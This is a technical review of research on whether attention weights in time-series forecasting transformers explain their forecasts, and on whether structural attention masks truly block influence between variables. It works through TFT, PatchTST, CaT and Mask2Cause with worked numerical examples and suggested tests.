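People who build forecasting models often present attention weights as evidence of what a model has learned. If a model that forecasts electricity demand gives its largest weights to the same hour on previous days, it seems to have learned the daily cycle and to base its forecast on it. But the weights could follow the daily cycle even if the forecast hardly depended on them, so this interpretation needs testing in forecasting models, just as it does in text classifiers.

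### A forecaster built to be read

The case for reading a forecasting model's attention weights is strongest when its designers intended them to be read. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) introduced such a model, the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT). It forecasts several future time steps at once from different kinds of input. For grocery sales, it uses fixed facts such as the shop's city, records up to the present such as past sales, and dates known in advance such as public holidays.

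Attention over time steps gives a weight to each past day, but not to each variable recorded on that day. TFT therefore has a second set of weights, called variable selection weights. At each time step $t$, a small network gives every variable $j$ a weight $v_t^{(j)}$, and a softmax makes these weights sum to 1. The model then averages the variables' vectors:

$$\tilde{\xi}_t=\sum_j v_t^{(j)}\,\tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$$

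Here $\tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$ is the vector for variable $j$ after that variable's own network has processed it. The network's last step brings the vector to a standard scale, apart from some learned adjustments, so the large weights on very short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found in BERT are probably less of a problem here.

An LSTM then processes the averaged vectors in time order, and a single attention layer lets each step of the forecast draw on earlier steps. Lim and colleagues used only one attention layer to keep the model explainable. That layer can still have several heads, each with its own grid. In an ordinary transformer, averaging those grids can mislead, because each head has its own value vectors. TFT's heads share their value vectors, so averaging the heads' outputs gives the same result as averaging their weights first:

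$$\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_h\,(VW_V)=\Big(\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_h\Big)VW_V$$

where $A_h$ is the grid of head $h$ and $VW_V$ holds the shared value vectors.

Suppose one head gives two past hours weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, so the averaged weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If both heads use the values 10 and 20 for those hours, their outputs are 11 and 19. These average 15, which is also the result of applying the averaged weights to the values. But if the second head used the values 40 and 0, its output would be 4 and the average of the two outputs would be 7.5. The first hour would supply 6.5 of that 7.5, even though the two hours would still have equal averaged weights.

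TFT's averaged grid is therefore an exact record of how its attention layer mixes positions. Although there is no earlier attention layer, the LSTM has already mixed information across positions. The vector for nine o'clock on Monday can contain information from the hours before it, so a column's label is no more reliable than it was in the 2019 text classifiers. The LSTM's output can also reach the forecast through connections that skip the attention layer, and learned gates can shrink that layer's contribution almost to nothing without changing the grid.

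### What TFT's weights showed

Lim and colleagues trained TFT on four datasets and averaged the weights over many forecasts to describe the model's general behaviour as well as single cases. The table shows the past inputs with the largest median selection weights and the typical pattern of attention over time.

| Data | History used | Steps forecast | Past inputs with the largest weights | Attention over time |
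|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 168 hours | 24 hours | Hour of day (0.46), past use (0.36) | Spikes at daily intervals |
| Motorway traffic | 168 hours | 24 hours | Past traffic (0.47), hour of day (0.30) | Spikes at daily intervals |
| Grocery sales | 90 days | 30 days | Past sales (0.32), national holidays (0.14) | Weaker weekly pattern, with most weight on the last few days |
| Stock-market volatility | 252 trading days | 5 trading days | Past volatility (0.65), daily returns (0.16) | Even on average |

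Among the inputs known in advance for grocery sales, national holidays had the largest median weight (0.22), followed by promotions (0.17). A retailer would probably find this ranking sensible.

The selection weights are shares within a group of inputs, so some are easy to misread. In the electricity data, the customer's identifier has a weight of 1.000 because it is the only input in the group of fixed facts, and it would have that weight even if it were useless. A small weight can also mislead. Among the past inputs in the grocery data, the day of the week has a median weight of only 0.007, yet the attention weights show a weekly pattern. The model may get the weekly cycle from the sales figures, or from the day of the week, which is also an input known in advance.

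Lim and colleagues also used attention to look for unusual periods in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. For each date, they measured how far the attention weights $p$ were from their long-run average $q$:

$$\kappa(p,q)=\sqrt{1-\sum_j\sqrt{p_jq_j}}$$

This distance is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Its average over the forecast steps rose in periods of high volatility, including the 2008 financial crisis. The model spread its attention evenly over the past in calm periods and attended more to sharp changes of trend in turbulent ones. The period examined, 2001 to 2015, was part of the model's training data, so these results don't show that the distance would rise in a new crisis.

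All these patterns are patterns in the weights. Lim and colleagues did not remove the most heavily weighted hours or variables from a trained TFT and check whether its forecasts changed. In their closest experiments, they replaced a component, retrained the network and measured its accuracy. In one version, they replaced the computed attention weights with a fixed grid that the network learned once and used for every forecast. In another, they made the variable selection weights fixed in the same way.

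Fixing the selection weights increased the error of TFT's 90th-percentile forecasts by 4.1% on average. Altering the attention layer or the LSTM had the largest effects, with average increases of more than 6%. In the electricity data, attention mattered more than the LSTM. These results are evidence that weights that adapt to each forecast improve the model. They don't show that a daily spike in attention marks the hours a particular forecast depends on, because each altered network had learned its own way of forecasting.

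Lim and colleagues expect the patterns to help build trust, because experts can compare them with their own knowledge. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, this comparison tests only plausibility.

### When attention and the forecast peak at different hours

In *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak*, Akamatsu and Yamanaka (2026) tested the more specific claim that attention shows when a model expects electricity demand to be highest. Grid operators care about the peak hour, and a forecast that is accurate on average can still put the peak at the wrong time.

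Their model forecasts Panama's demand for the next 24 hours. It turns the past week of demand into an image, which a transformer designed for images condenses into a single vector, used as the query. The keys and values come from 24 tokens, one for each hour of the coming day, which contain the weather at three locations and calendar information such as holidays. Each forecast therefore has 24 attention weights, averaged over eight heads, that show how much the model draws on each future hour. A reader might take the hour with the largest weight as the hour in which the model expects demand to peak.

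Akamatsu and Yamanaka compared the peak of the forecast and the peak of the attention weights with the actual peak on 31 days in January 2019. The forecast peak had a median error of 0 hours and fell in the right hour on 51.6% of days. The attention peak had a median error of 5 hours and never fell in the right hour. The forecast peak was closer to the actual peak on 27 days, the attention peak was closer on two, and they tied on two.

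The position of the largest weight can be unreliable when the weights are nearly equal, so they also added up the attention within one hour of each peak. Equal weights would put 12.5% of the attention in this three-hour window. The model's weights put about 14.5% around the actual peak (1.16 times as much) and about 13.9% around the forecast peak (1.11 times as much). Attention was only slightly concentrated around either peak.

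Yet the weights were far from random, since the pattern on a typical day had a correlation of 0.83 with the average pattern. When the researchers replaced the weather for all 24 hours with its average from the training data, the weights became almost equal, and the slight concentration around the actual peak disappeared. The pattern therefore came from the weather and not just from a fixed tendency to give certain hours more weight. But this test doesn't show how the weights affect the forecast, which an explanation of the forecast would need to show.

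This model's attention map shows a smooth, repeatable pattern that reacts to sensible inputs, which a reader could easily mistake for an explanation of the peak. The map is also not a useful warning signal, because forecasts were not noticeably worse on days when attention and the forecast disagreed more (a rank correlation of 0.08).

Akamatsu and Yamanaka trained the model three times with different random numbers and compared the results on 30 days that all three runs shared.

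| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error of the forecast peak | 0 hours | 0 hours | 0 hours |
| Median error of the attention peak | 4.5 hours | 6.0 hours | 1.0 hour |
| Forecast peak exactly right | 53.3% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| Attention peak exactly right | 0% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| Days on which the forecast was closer | 26 | 25 | 22 |
| Days on which attention was closer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
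| Correlation of each day's weights with the average pattern | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The forecast was closer to the peak than attention was in every run, but the size of the gap varied widely. Judged by the third model alone, attention would seem to mark the peak to within about an hour, but this may be a coincidence. That model's weights followed much the same pattern each day, and demand tends to peak at similar hours. If the highest weight usually fell near the usual peak hour, the median error would be small even if attention did not track the peak from day to day.

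The mismatch may be partly because the model could get the time of the peak from past demand, which reaches the forecast without passing through these attention weights. Simply repeating last week's demand also gave a median error of 0 hours and was exactly right on 51.6% of days. The model might use the weather to predict how high demand goes, or to refine the forecast in other ways. An afternoon's heat might also raise demand some hours later, so even a model that used the weather well might attend to one hour and forecast the peak at another.

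The study covers one month in one country, tests one unusual architecture, and uses the actual weather in place of a weather forecast. It also averages the attention heads, which could hide a single head that followed the peak. Its main limitation is that it tests only one interpretation of the weights. A single query serves the whole 24-hour forecast, so nothing in the design ties the weight on six o'clock to the demand forecast for six o'clock. Akamatsu and Yamanaka acknowledge this and reject only the claim that attention shows the hour for which the model predicts peak demand. The weights might still rank the hours correctly by how much their weather affects the forecast. Testing this would require changing the weather inputs one hour at a time and measuring the change in the forecast.

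### Masking variables in hospital forecasts

An experiment with hospital data came closer to testing dependence, and its result favours attention. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, built a forecaster for measurements that hospitals take at irregular times, such as a patient's sodium or lactate. For each variable, the model keeps the last value, the time since it was measured and the recent rate of change. One attention step lets variables draw on each other's last values, and a second does the same for their rates of change. The model then adds the results to the last value of the variable it is forecasting:

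$$\hat y_{t+\Delta T}=x_t+\hat y_r+\hat y_s$$

Here $x_t$ is the last value, and $\hat y_r$ and $\hat y_s$ are corrections from the two attention steps.

In one of their cases, a patient's lactate was already dangerously high at 16.96 and rose to 22.42. The model forecast 21.33, the last value plus corrections of 4.13 and 0.24. The largest attention weights were on bicarbonate (0.22), lactate itself (0.17) and breathing rate (0.11). Joshi and Hauskrecht give a medical reason for each: bicarbonate counteracts acid, lactate makes the blood more acidic, and faster breathing helps the body compensate.

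These reasons are plausible, but the weights explain less about this patient than they seem to. Most of the forecast is the last lactate value, which bypasses attention. In the published equations, the queries depend only on which variable the model is forecasting, and the keys depend only on how long ago each variable was measured and whether earlier measurements exist, so the measured values don't affect the weights. A healthy patient who had the same tests at the same times would get exactly the same weights, so they can't explain why the model forecast such a high lactate for this one. The weights show which variables the corrections draw on, but the value vectors and later steps determine the size and direction of those corrections.

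Joshi and Hauskrecht tested faithfulness on a dataset of intensive-care stays with 37 variables. They set the attention weights of the three most attended variables to zero in both attention steps, rescaled the rest and measured the forecasting error. They then did the same with the three least attended variables. Masking the top three raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, to about 19 times its normal value of about 0.0023. Masking the bottom three changed the error by only about −0.00001. They concluded that the weights are faithful.

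Masking the three most attended variables has an effect too large to dismiss. A high weight doesn't guarantee such an effect, since Serrano and Smith often found that removing the largest weight left a text classifier's decision unchanged. The model clearly depends on its attention steps, and the most attended variables strongly influence what those steps produce.

The comparison with the bottom three adds little, however. With 37 variables, the three smallest weights are probably tiny, and setting a tiny weight to zero barely changes an average, no matter how the model uses that average. There was also no random control, so the test can't show how much more zeroing the top three weights hurts the forecasts than zeroing a random three. Even a random three would usually carry less weight than the top three, so shuffling all the weights among the variables would be a useful further comparison.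 It would show whether it matters which variable gets which weight.

Rescaling the remaining weights may have caused some of the rise in error. If the top three variables hold 70% of the weight, removing them more than triples the weight on every other variable, and such a mixture may never have occurred in training. The forecast is still the last value plus a correction, so part of the rise in error may come from a badly distorted correction rather than from missing information. Comparing the masked model with one that only repeats the last value would help separate these two causes.

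The effect also varied greatly between variables. For oxygen saturation, masking the top three multiplied the error by more than 130. For troponin I, a marker of heart damage, it raised the error by only 19%. A single average is therefore a poor guide to how far a clinician could rely on the weights for a particular test. Joshi and Hauskrecht report a narrow confidence interval around the average, but they computed it by resampling the predictions of one model on one dataset. The clinically sensible attention patterns they summarize, such as attention to phosphate and urea nitrogen when forecasting creatinine, come from a different hospital dataset, for which they report no masking test.

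### Recent weeks matter anyway

*Modalities Should Talk to Each Other* (Hashemi, Hooshmand and Razzaghi, 2026) did include a random control, but had another problem. Its model forecasts influenza-like illness in the United States 12 weeks ahead, using 36 weeks of surveillance figures and a text summary for each week. One attention step adds information from the text to the model's representation of the figures, and another does the reverse.

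For each attention step, they masked the three weeks with the largest weights, three random weeks or the three weeks with the smallest weights, and measured how much the forecasting error rose. In the direction they call text-to-numerical, the error rose by 1.44 when they masked the top three weeks, 0.17 for random weeks and 0.003 for the bottom three. The model's normal error averaged about 1.12, so masking the top three weeks more than doubled it. In the opposite direction, the increases were 0.035, 0.020 and 0.017. The increases ranked in the same order for every number of masked weeks they tried, from one to 12.

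The text-to-numerical result is weaker evidence for attention than it first appears. The top weeks mattered more than eight times as much as random ones, but Hashemi and colleagues point out that the most attended weeks in this direction were overwhelmingly the most recent. The latest figures and reports are valuable to almost any epidemic forecast, so masking them would probably do a lot of damage even if the attention weights revealed nothing else about what the model uses. Recency is therefore a confound, a second factor that varies with attention and could account for the result.

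The random control doesn't remove this confound. Three weeks chosen at random from 36 will include none of the last three about 76% of the time, so the random weeks usually have lower weights than the top three and are also older.

One way to separate the effect of attention from that of recency would be to mask the three most recent weeks, whatever their weights, and compare the loss of accuracy with that from masking the three highest-weighted weeks. If the losses were equal, the attention ranking would be no more informative than the order of the weeks. A better test would compare weeks of the same age that receive high weights in some forecasts and low weights in others. Hashemi and colleagues say that a convincing test would need to vary recency and attention independently, probably with a longer and more varied dataset.

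The weights may be faithful despite the confound. If the model depends mainly on recent weeks and attends mainly to recent weeks, its attention map is accurate on that point. But people could have guessed this without the map, and the experiment can't show whether the rest of the map is accurate. The same applies to TFT's grocery forecasts, where the model attended mostly to the last few days.

Two further problems limit what the influenza result shows. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that masking whole weeks gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. They also label the directions inconsistently. In their equations, the text-to-numerical step draws on the surveillance figures, but elsewhere they describe masking in this direction as removing text. The large effect could therefore have come from losing either recent reports or recent figures, and a reader would need to know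 which before using the weights as an explanation.

### When equal weights forecast as well

All these attempts to explain a forecast assume that it depends on how the model distributes its attention. Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, found that the forecasts of several models hardly depend on this. They mostly replaced the computed attention weights with something simpler, trained the models, and compared the errors. In one version, every token gave equal weight to all tokens. In another, each token attended only to itself, so attention moved no information between positions. They also tried removing the attention output.

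The table shows the mean squared error of PatchTST and Timer with each kind of attention. Timer is a large forecaster designed for training on many datasets. The transformer readings come from electrical equipment.

| Model and data | Computed weights | Equal weights | Each token attends only to itself | No attention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, electrical transformer readings | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.384 |
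| PatchTST, weather | 0.162 | 0.154 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| Timer, electricity use | 0.133 | 0.135 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| Timer, road traffic | 0.350 | 0.358 | 0.397 | 0.394 |

PatchTST did slightly better on these data without computed attention weights, which agrees with Kim and Kim's result for a PatchTST trained without attention. Liang and colleagues also report results for iTransformer, but its figures in the published tables are identical to PatchTST's, so they don't count as separate evidence.

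Timer's error, by contrast, rose by 13 to 16% without any attention output, but by only about 2% with equal weights. Its forecasts apparently depended on combining information from different positions, but little on the exact proportions. This result does not hold for every model and dataset. With equal weights, Lag-Llama, another large forecaster, did much better on one set of airline passenger numbers, but its error on solar power rose by 28%.

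These experiments mostly show that a model can learn to forecast well without computed attention weights. A model that has them might still rely on them. Liang and colleagues therefore also interfered with attention in a forecaster they had already trained, using the formula

$$A=(1-\alpha)\,\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}+\epsilon\right)+\frac{\alpha}{T}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\epsilon$ is random noise. With $\alpha=1$, all the weights are equal. With $\alpha=0$ and a great deal of noise, the weights are close to random. Neither change noticeably harmed the forecasts. Similar interference with the feed-forward part harmed them badly, so the model was not simply immune to damage.

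By contrast, Kim and Kim found that a trained PatchTST got worse when they switched off its attention. Switching attention off removes the layer's output, while averaging still produces a mixture of value vectors. Both results make sense if the trained model needs some such mixture but not particular weights, although differences between the models and datasets could also explain why the results differ.

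Liang and colleagues compared PatchTST with a transformer that classifies images, to check whether such tests can detect attention that matters. Making all the attention weights equal in the trained image classifier cut its accuracy from 89.8% to 33.4%. Erasing the vectors that encode token order cut the image classifier's accuracy to 32.4% but left PatchTST's error at 0.142. PatchTST's final linear step has separate parameters for each position, so it can still use the order of the patches even if attention can't.

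They then made artificial data in which they knew what a good forecaster should attend to. The data was a smooth wave with a triangular bump every 80 steps. Each bump's height depended only on the height of the previous bump and some randomness, so a model had to use the latest bump to forecast the next one. PatchTST gave patches with bumps about the same attention as patches without them. In one example, it gave almost no attention to the latest bump and forecast the wrong height for the next one.

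This shows that attention failed to learn something useful, which is different from failing to explain. The model did poorly on the bumps, and its attention map correctly showed little weight on them. Someone who knew how the data worked could have used the map to spot the problem. Liang and colleagues suspect that the first step, which turns short stretches of a series into vectors, gives attention too little information. They tried three other designs for that step, but the forecasts still did not depend on computed attention weights, so the cause must be at least partly elsewhere.

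TFT may be an exception. Its accuracy suffered when Lim and colleagues replaced its attention weights with a fixed, learned grid, whereas a similar replacement in PatchTST left accuracy stable even on electricity and traffic data. Unlike PatchTST, TFT attends to single time steps and has only one attention layer, and either difference might make its weights more important. The PatchTST result therefore doesn't show that TFT's daily attention spikes are irrelevant.

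If a forecaster does equally well with equal attention weights, the differences between the weights in its attention map don't explain its accuracy. The map still accurately records the proportions in which each head mixed the value vectors, and it may help to explain an individual forecast. Liang and colleagues measured the average error, and two sets of weights can have the same average error but produce different forecasts for the same day. If demand is 100, forecasts of 95 and 105 have the same squared error. To find out whether a map explains a particular forecast, one has to compare that forecast with the one the same model makes after its attention weights are changed.

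## What does a structural mask guarantee, and where does influence get past it?

Attention weights aren't enough to establish which inputs a forecast depends on. A structural mask is meant to guarantee in advance that certain inputs can't affect certain forecasts. Whether it succeeds depends on details that are easy to miss in a diagram of the mask.

Suppose a small river-forecasting model has one token each for rainfall in the hills, the river level upstream and the river level downstream. The designer's graph has an arrow from rainfall to the upstream level and another from the upstream level to the downstream level. Each variable may also attend to itself. The mask therefore blocks the downstream token from attending to rainfall.

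### What one masked layer guarantees

Suppose the model has a single layer, and the downstream token has a score of 1 for the upstream level and 0 for itself. The mask sets its score for rainfall to minus infinity, so the weights are 0 for rainfall, 0.73 for the upstream level and 0.27 for itself. If the value vectors are single numbers, 20 for the upstream level and 30 for the downstream level, the head outputs 22.7. No change in the rainfall record can alter this output, because rainfall adds nothing to the weighted average or to the total by which softmax divides.

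A designer could instead compute the ordinary weights first and then multiply the forbidden ones by zero, without rescaling the rest. The grid would again show a zero for rainfall, but rainfall's score would still be part of the total, so raising that score from 0 to 3 would lower the head's output from 17.9 to 3.5. *Mask2Cause* also argues against unrescaled gates in an appendix, because they shrink a token's output when the token has few permitted sources and so reward the model for opening more links.

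Setting the masked attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax guarantees that changing the rainfall record alone won't change the downstream forecast. The forecast can still reflect rain, because the upstream level, which the model can still use, rises after rain. Likewise, a hospital that masks a patient's sex can't conclude that its forecasts are the same for men and women, because the permitted measurements may differ between them.

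### Influence along paths

A second layer weakens the guarantee. Suppose that in both layers the upstream token gives 0.4 of its weight to rainfall and 0.6 to itself, and the downstream token gives 0.3 to the upstream level and 0.7 to itself. Call the three starting values $R$, $U$ and $D$, and leave out everything except the averaging. After two layers, the downstream token holds

$$0.3\,(0.4R+0.6U)+0.7\,(0.3U+0.7D)=0.12R+0.39U+0.49D$$

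A rise of 10 in rainfall now raises the downstream value by 1.2, although both layers' grids have a zero where the downstream row meets the rainfall column. The first layer copies rainfall into the upstream token, and the second copies the upstream token into the downstream one.

One can work out which influences are possible from the mask alone. Write it as a matrix $M$, with a row for each variable that attends and a column for each variable it may attend to, in the order rainfall, upstream, downstream. Multiplying $M$ by itself once for each extra layer counts the routes:

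$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\2&1&0\\1&2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom-left entry, for rainfall's influence on the downstream level, is 0 with one layer and 1 with two. With three layers it is 3, because the signal can stay in place for one layer at any of three points along the way. An entry above zero means that influence is possible, but a trained model may not use it.

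Li and Guo (2026), in *Hasse Diagrams for Attention*, derived this rule for any minus-infinity mask that is the same in every layer. They count the residual connection as a link from each token to itself, so the diagonal contains ones even if the mask forbids a token to attend to itself. They also proved that extra layers can only add possible influences and that the pattern stops changing. With $n$ variables this takes at most $n-1$ layers, since the shortest route between two variables has at most $n-1$ steps.

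If the graph has no loops, a hard mask still provides a useful guarantee in a deep model. A variable can affect a forecast only if a path of arrows leads from it to the variable being forecast. Adding layers will not let the downstream level affect the rainfall forecast, because the top-right entry is zero in every power of $M$.

If a graph has loops, a mask may not even rule out the influence of any variable. *Mask2Cause* allows feedback between variables, and one of its test systems, Lorenz-96, is a ring of ten variables. Each depends on itself, the two before it and the one after it. Suppose a model had exactly the right mask for this system. With one layer, four variables could affect each forecast. With two layers, seven could, and with three or more, all ten could. The mask would still determine the routes that influence can take.

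Indirect influence can be useful. Suppose water takes an hour to get from the hills to the upstream gauge and another hour to reach the downstream one. The downstream level two hours from now depends on rain that is falling now and has not yet raised the upstream level. A model that forecasts two hours ahead in one step should use that rain. But then the designer can't cite the missing link between rainfall and the downstream level as evidence that the downstream forecast ignores rainfall. When layers are stacked, the mask can at best restrict the forecast to direct and indirect causes, not to direct causes alone.

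Depth also makes the attention grids harder to interpret when there is no structural mask. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) reports that attention scores recovered the links between series much more accurately in one-layer transformers than in deep ones, where the scores revealed little. But on nonlinear data with long-range effects, an attribution method that works backwards from the prediction showed that deeper models had learned the structure better.

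### Forbidden variables that keep some weight

A mask may also fail within a single layer, if the forbidden weight isn't exactly zero. One cause is the formula in the first section, which multiplies the scores by 0 or 1 before the softmax. If the downstream token has a score of 2 for the upstream level, and the mask turns its score for rainfall into 0, rainfall still gets a weight of 0.12. If the score for the upstream level is −1, rainfall gets 0.73, which is more than the permitted variable gets. A variable that isn't allowed to attend to anything would have a score of 0 for every variable, and so would attend to all of them equally.

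A soft gate has a similar effect. A gate of 0.01 subtracts about 4.6 from a score, but the model computes its scores from the data, and they have no fixed upper limit. If rainfall scores 8 and the upstream level scores 2, the gate lowers rainfall's score to 3.4, but rainfall still gets a weight of 0.80.

The gates that *Mask2Cause* learns are much further open than that. For links that are absent from the true graph, they average 0.164 on Lorenz-96 and 0.208 on simulated data from a vector autoregression. If the gates for the four true sources on Lorenz-96 were fully open and all the scores were equal, the six variables that should have no influence would together still get about 20% of the weight.

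These gates may be good enough for discovering a graph, since that only requires true links to have higher gate values than false ones. A threshold then converts the gates into a list of links. But the trained forecaster still runs with the original gates, so a gate can be partly open between two variables that the published graph shows as unlinked. To guarantee that the model uses only the published links, the designer would have to put the graph back into the model as a hard mask and measure the forecasts again.

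### Mixing outside attention

An attention mask doesn't control what happens before or after attention, so variables can still influence each other there. For example, a time-step token already combines several variables. Less obviously, a normalisation step that works across variables also lets one affect another.

Suppose the model subtracts the average of the three current readings from each of them. With readings of 3 for rainfall, 6 for the upstream level and 9 for the downstream level, the average is 6 and the downstream token starts from 3. If rainfall rises to 12, the average becomes 9 and the downstream token starts from 0, although the downstream reading hasn't changed. Rainfall has affected the downstream token before the mask is applied. Rainfall can also get past the mask if someone preparing the data fills in a missing river level from that day's rainfall, or if a final layer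 computes each forecast from all the tokens.

Steps that process each token separately cannot mix variables if each token holds only one, which is why Li and Guo's rule leaves these steps out. *Mask2Cause* gives each variable its own token, normalises each token by itself, and applies the feed-forward network and the final prediction step to one token at a time. Variables can then mix only in attention, which makes the mask much easier to check.

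### How the Causal Transformer avoids indirect influence

The Causal Transformer (CaT) of Vowels and colleagues has several layers, but it is designed to let each variable draw only on its direct causes, called its parents.

In an ordinary transformer, the keys and value vectors of the second layer come from the output of the first. That is how rainfall got from the upstream token into the downstream one. CaT computes the keys and value vectors of every layer from the original inputs instead. Only the query changes from layer to layer. It starts as a learned vector that contains no data, and in later layers it comes from the previous layer's output for the same variable. If $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is that output for variable $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

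$$h_i^{(\ell)}=F\big(h_i^{(\ell-1)},\ \text{original inputs of the parents of } i\big)$$

The starting vector $h_i^{(0)}$ is the same for every example, so after one layer the downstream vector depends only on the upstream reading. The second layer combines that vector with the same upstream reading, so its output also depends only on that reading, and the same holds for any number of layers. Vowels and colleagues use this argument to prove that a prediction depends only on the variable's parents.

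CaT also prevents each variable from attending to itself, because the model is trained to predict its own inputs and could otherwise copy them. Vowels and colleagues tested it on tabular data about people and on simulated data, but not on forecasting. A forecaster of this kind would probably need each variable's past as a separate input, with an arrow from that past to the variable's future.

Indirect effects do appear when someone uses CaT to estimate an intervention's effect. To find how more rain affects the downstream level, the procedure sets the rainfall, predicts the upstream level, puts that prediction back into the data and then predicts the downstream level. One can inspect the intermediate prediction, whereas a stack of masked layers carries the effect inside its vectors. Vowels and colleagues warn that errors can build up over a long chain, since each prediction becomes an input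 to the next.

For comparison, they also built a masked network without attention, for which the same graph gives a weaker guarantee. Its first layer passes signals only along the graph's arrows, and later layers also let each variable keep what it has received. In the river example, information about rainfall would reach the upstream units in the first layer and the downstream units in the second. The network still could not copy a variable to its own prediction, but it could use indirect causes as well as direct ones.

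### Does CaT's mask really set weights to zero?

The proof for CaT requires every forbidden weight to be exactly zero. Vowels and colleagues list this as an assumption and say that their formula enforces it, but the formula as printed leaves the forbidden variables with some weight. The same formula appears in the 2024 version of the paper. The rest of the argument is sound, so the proof would hold with a correct mask.

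One of the paper's results suggests that the code differs from the formula. In a simulated example, the outcome equals a combination of its parents plus random noise with a variance of 1, so a model that uses only the parents can't have an expected mean squared error below 1. Vowels and colleagues report an error of 1.004 for CaT with the correct graph.

If the forbidden variables had kept some weight, CaT could have had a much lower error, because its inputs included the outcome itself and another variable that the outcome affects. Ordinary models that could use this other variable, but not the outcome, had errors of about 0.56 to 0.62. Training reduces error, so CaT would very probably have used either variable if it could. Its error was close to 1, which is good evidence that the code behind this experiment did block them. However, this evidence is indirect and comes from one small dataset,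 and a new implementation based on the printed formula would have a mask that leaks.

The code also needs a special rule for variables without parents. Every score in such a variable's row is minus infinity, so softmax divides zero by zero. A programmer might fix this error by letting the variable attend to itself or by assigning equal weights to all variables, but either choice would break the guarantee for that variable.

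### What Mask2Cause shows about depth

*Mask2Cause* stacks ordinary self-attention layers, two by default, and uses the same learned gates in all of them. Each layer computes its keys and values from the previous layer's output, so information could pass from one variable to another through a third, even when the gate between the two is zero. The paper acknowledges this in an appendix.

The appendix argues that this doesn't happen in practice. If the upstream token carried rainfall's signal to the downstream forecast, it would have less room for the information used to forecast its own series. All the tokens also share the same feed-forward network, which makes it harder for one of them to become a specialized carrier. These constraints might make a detour less likely, but they don't rule it out. A token is a vector with many entries, so it may have room for both kinds of information, and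 the upstream forecast may depend on rainfall anyway.

An experiment in the appendix tests the argument by removing a true direct link, so that the model has to rely on an indirect path. In Lorenz-96, for example, it blocks the link from the variable two places back, whose signal can still arrive through the variable in between. The table shows the mean squared error for four of the six datasets. $F$ sets how turbulent the Lorenz-96 system is.

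| Data | All true links | One direct link per variable removed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-96, $F=40$, 500 time steps | 0.0287 | 0.0766 | 0.0480 |
| Lorenz-96, $F=10$, 250 time steps | 0.0090 | 0.0133 | 0.0043 |
| Vector autoregression, 1,000 time steps | 0.4997 | 0.5037 | 0.0040 |
| Vector autoregression, 500 time steps | 0.5220 | 0.5330 | 0.0110 |

Training penalises open gates, so a model could reduce its penalty by closing a direct link and using a detour. On Lorenz-96, closing all ten links would reduce the penalty by 0.002. The appendix concludes that the rise in error is much larger than this reduction. That is true for the most turbulent data, where the error rises by 24 times as much, but for the calmer system in the table it rises by only about twice as much.

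The experiment supports the claim that training will usually keep a true direct link, which is what matters for finding the graph. But the detour could still carry a good part of the signal, because the higher error shows only that it is worse than the direct link. Testing this would require a third model, with the same number of layers, in which the blocked variable can't get through at all. CaT's method of feeding the original inputs to every layer would be one way to build it. If the model with the detour made better forecasts than this third model, the detour would be carrying useful information.

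The appendix also varies the number of layers from 1 to 20. The learned gates still separate true links from false ones almost perfectly, although each figure comes from a single training run. But this score doesn't measure which inputs affect the forecasts. With three or more layers, even a perfect Lorenz-96 mask would allow all ten variables to affect every forecast. Every variable could therefore influence every other in the models with 4, 10 and 20 layers, despite their near-perfect scores.

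### Changing a forbidden input

The direct way to test whether a mask holds is to change a forbidden input and see whether the forecast moves. *Mask2Cause* similarly describes one series as having no effect on a model's forecast of another when changing the first series' history, with all the others fixed, leaves that forecast unchanged. None of the depth experiments in its appendix includes this test.

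For the river model, the tester first runs the same data twice to confirm that the forecasts are identical. They may differ if random training steps are still switched on, such as dropout, which disables parts of a network at random. The tester then replaces the rainfall record with a very different one, keeps the two river levels unchanged and compares the downstream forecasts. If the mask blocks rainfall, the forecasts will be the same apart from tiny rounding errors.

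The tester has to decide beforehand which forecasts should stay the same, because this depends on the design. The table shows what to expect in the river example.

| Design | Can rainfall move the downstream forecast? | Can the downstream level move the rainfall forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, forbidden weights exactly zero | No | No |
| Two or more stacked layers, forbidden weights exactly zero | Yes, through the upstream level | No |
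| CaT, forbidden weights exactly zero | No | No |
| CaT with the formula as printed | Yes | Yes |
| *Mask2Cause* with its learned gates | Yes | Yes |

For CaT, a variable without parents, such as rainfall, gives an especially clear test of the mask. If the proof applies, the model must predict the same rainfall for every example, whatever the inputs. Any variation in that prediction means something is getting past the mask.

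This check avoids the main objection to the removal tests described earlier, that a model may respond oddly to inputs unlike its training data. A hard mask should hold for any input, so even an unrealistic rainfall record is a fair test, and any change in the forecast beyond rounding error counts as a failure. Extreme values are useful because a nearly closed gate may let a variable through only when its score is very high. The tester should also change a permitted input and confirm that the forecast changes. Otherwise the model might pass only because the altered data never reached it.

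It helps to repeat the check on a model with random, untrained parameters. A trained model may hardly use an open route, and the effect could then be too small to notice but grow after retraining. With random parameters, an open route will usually have a noticeable effect. The procedure is quick because changing one variable tests its effect on all the forecasts at once, so ten variables need only ten altered runs for each stretch of data.

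A model with soft gates will fail a strict version of this check, so the useful measure is how far the forecast moves. If replacing the rainfall record moves the downstream forecast by 0.1, and an equally drastic change to the upstream level moves it by 10, the gate nearly blocks rainfall's influence on those data. If the movements are 3 and 10, the published graph, which has no arrow from rainfall to the downstream level, describes the forecaster poorly.

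## Do imposed or learned masks match the real causes?

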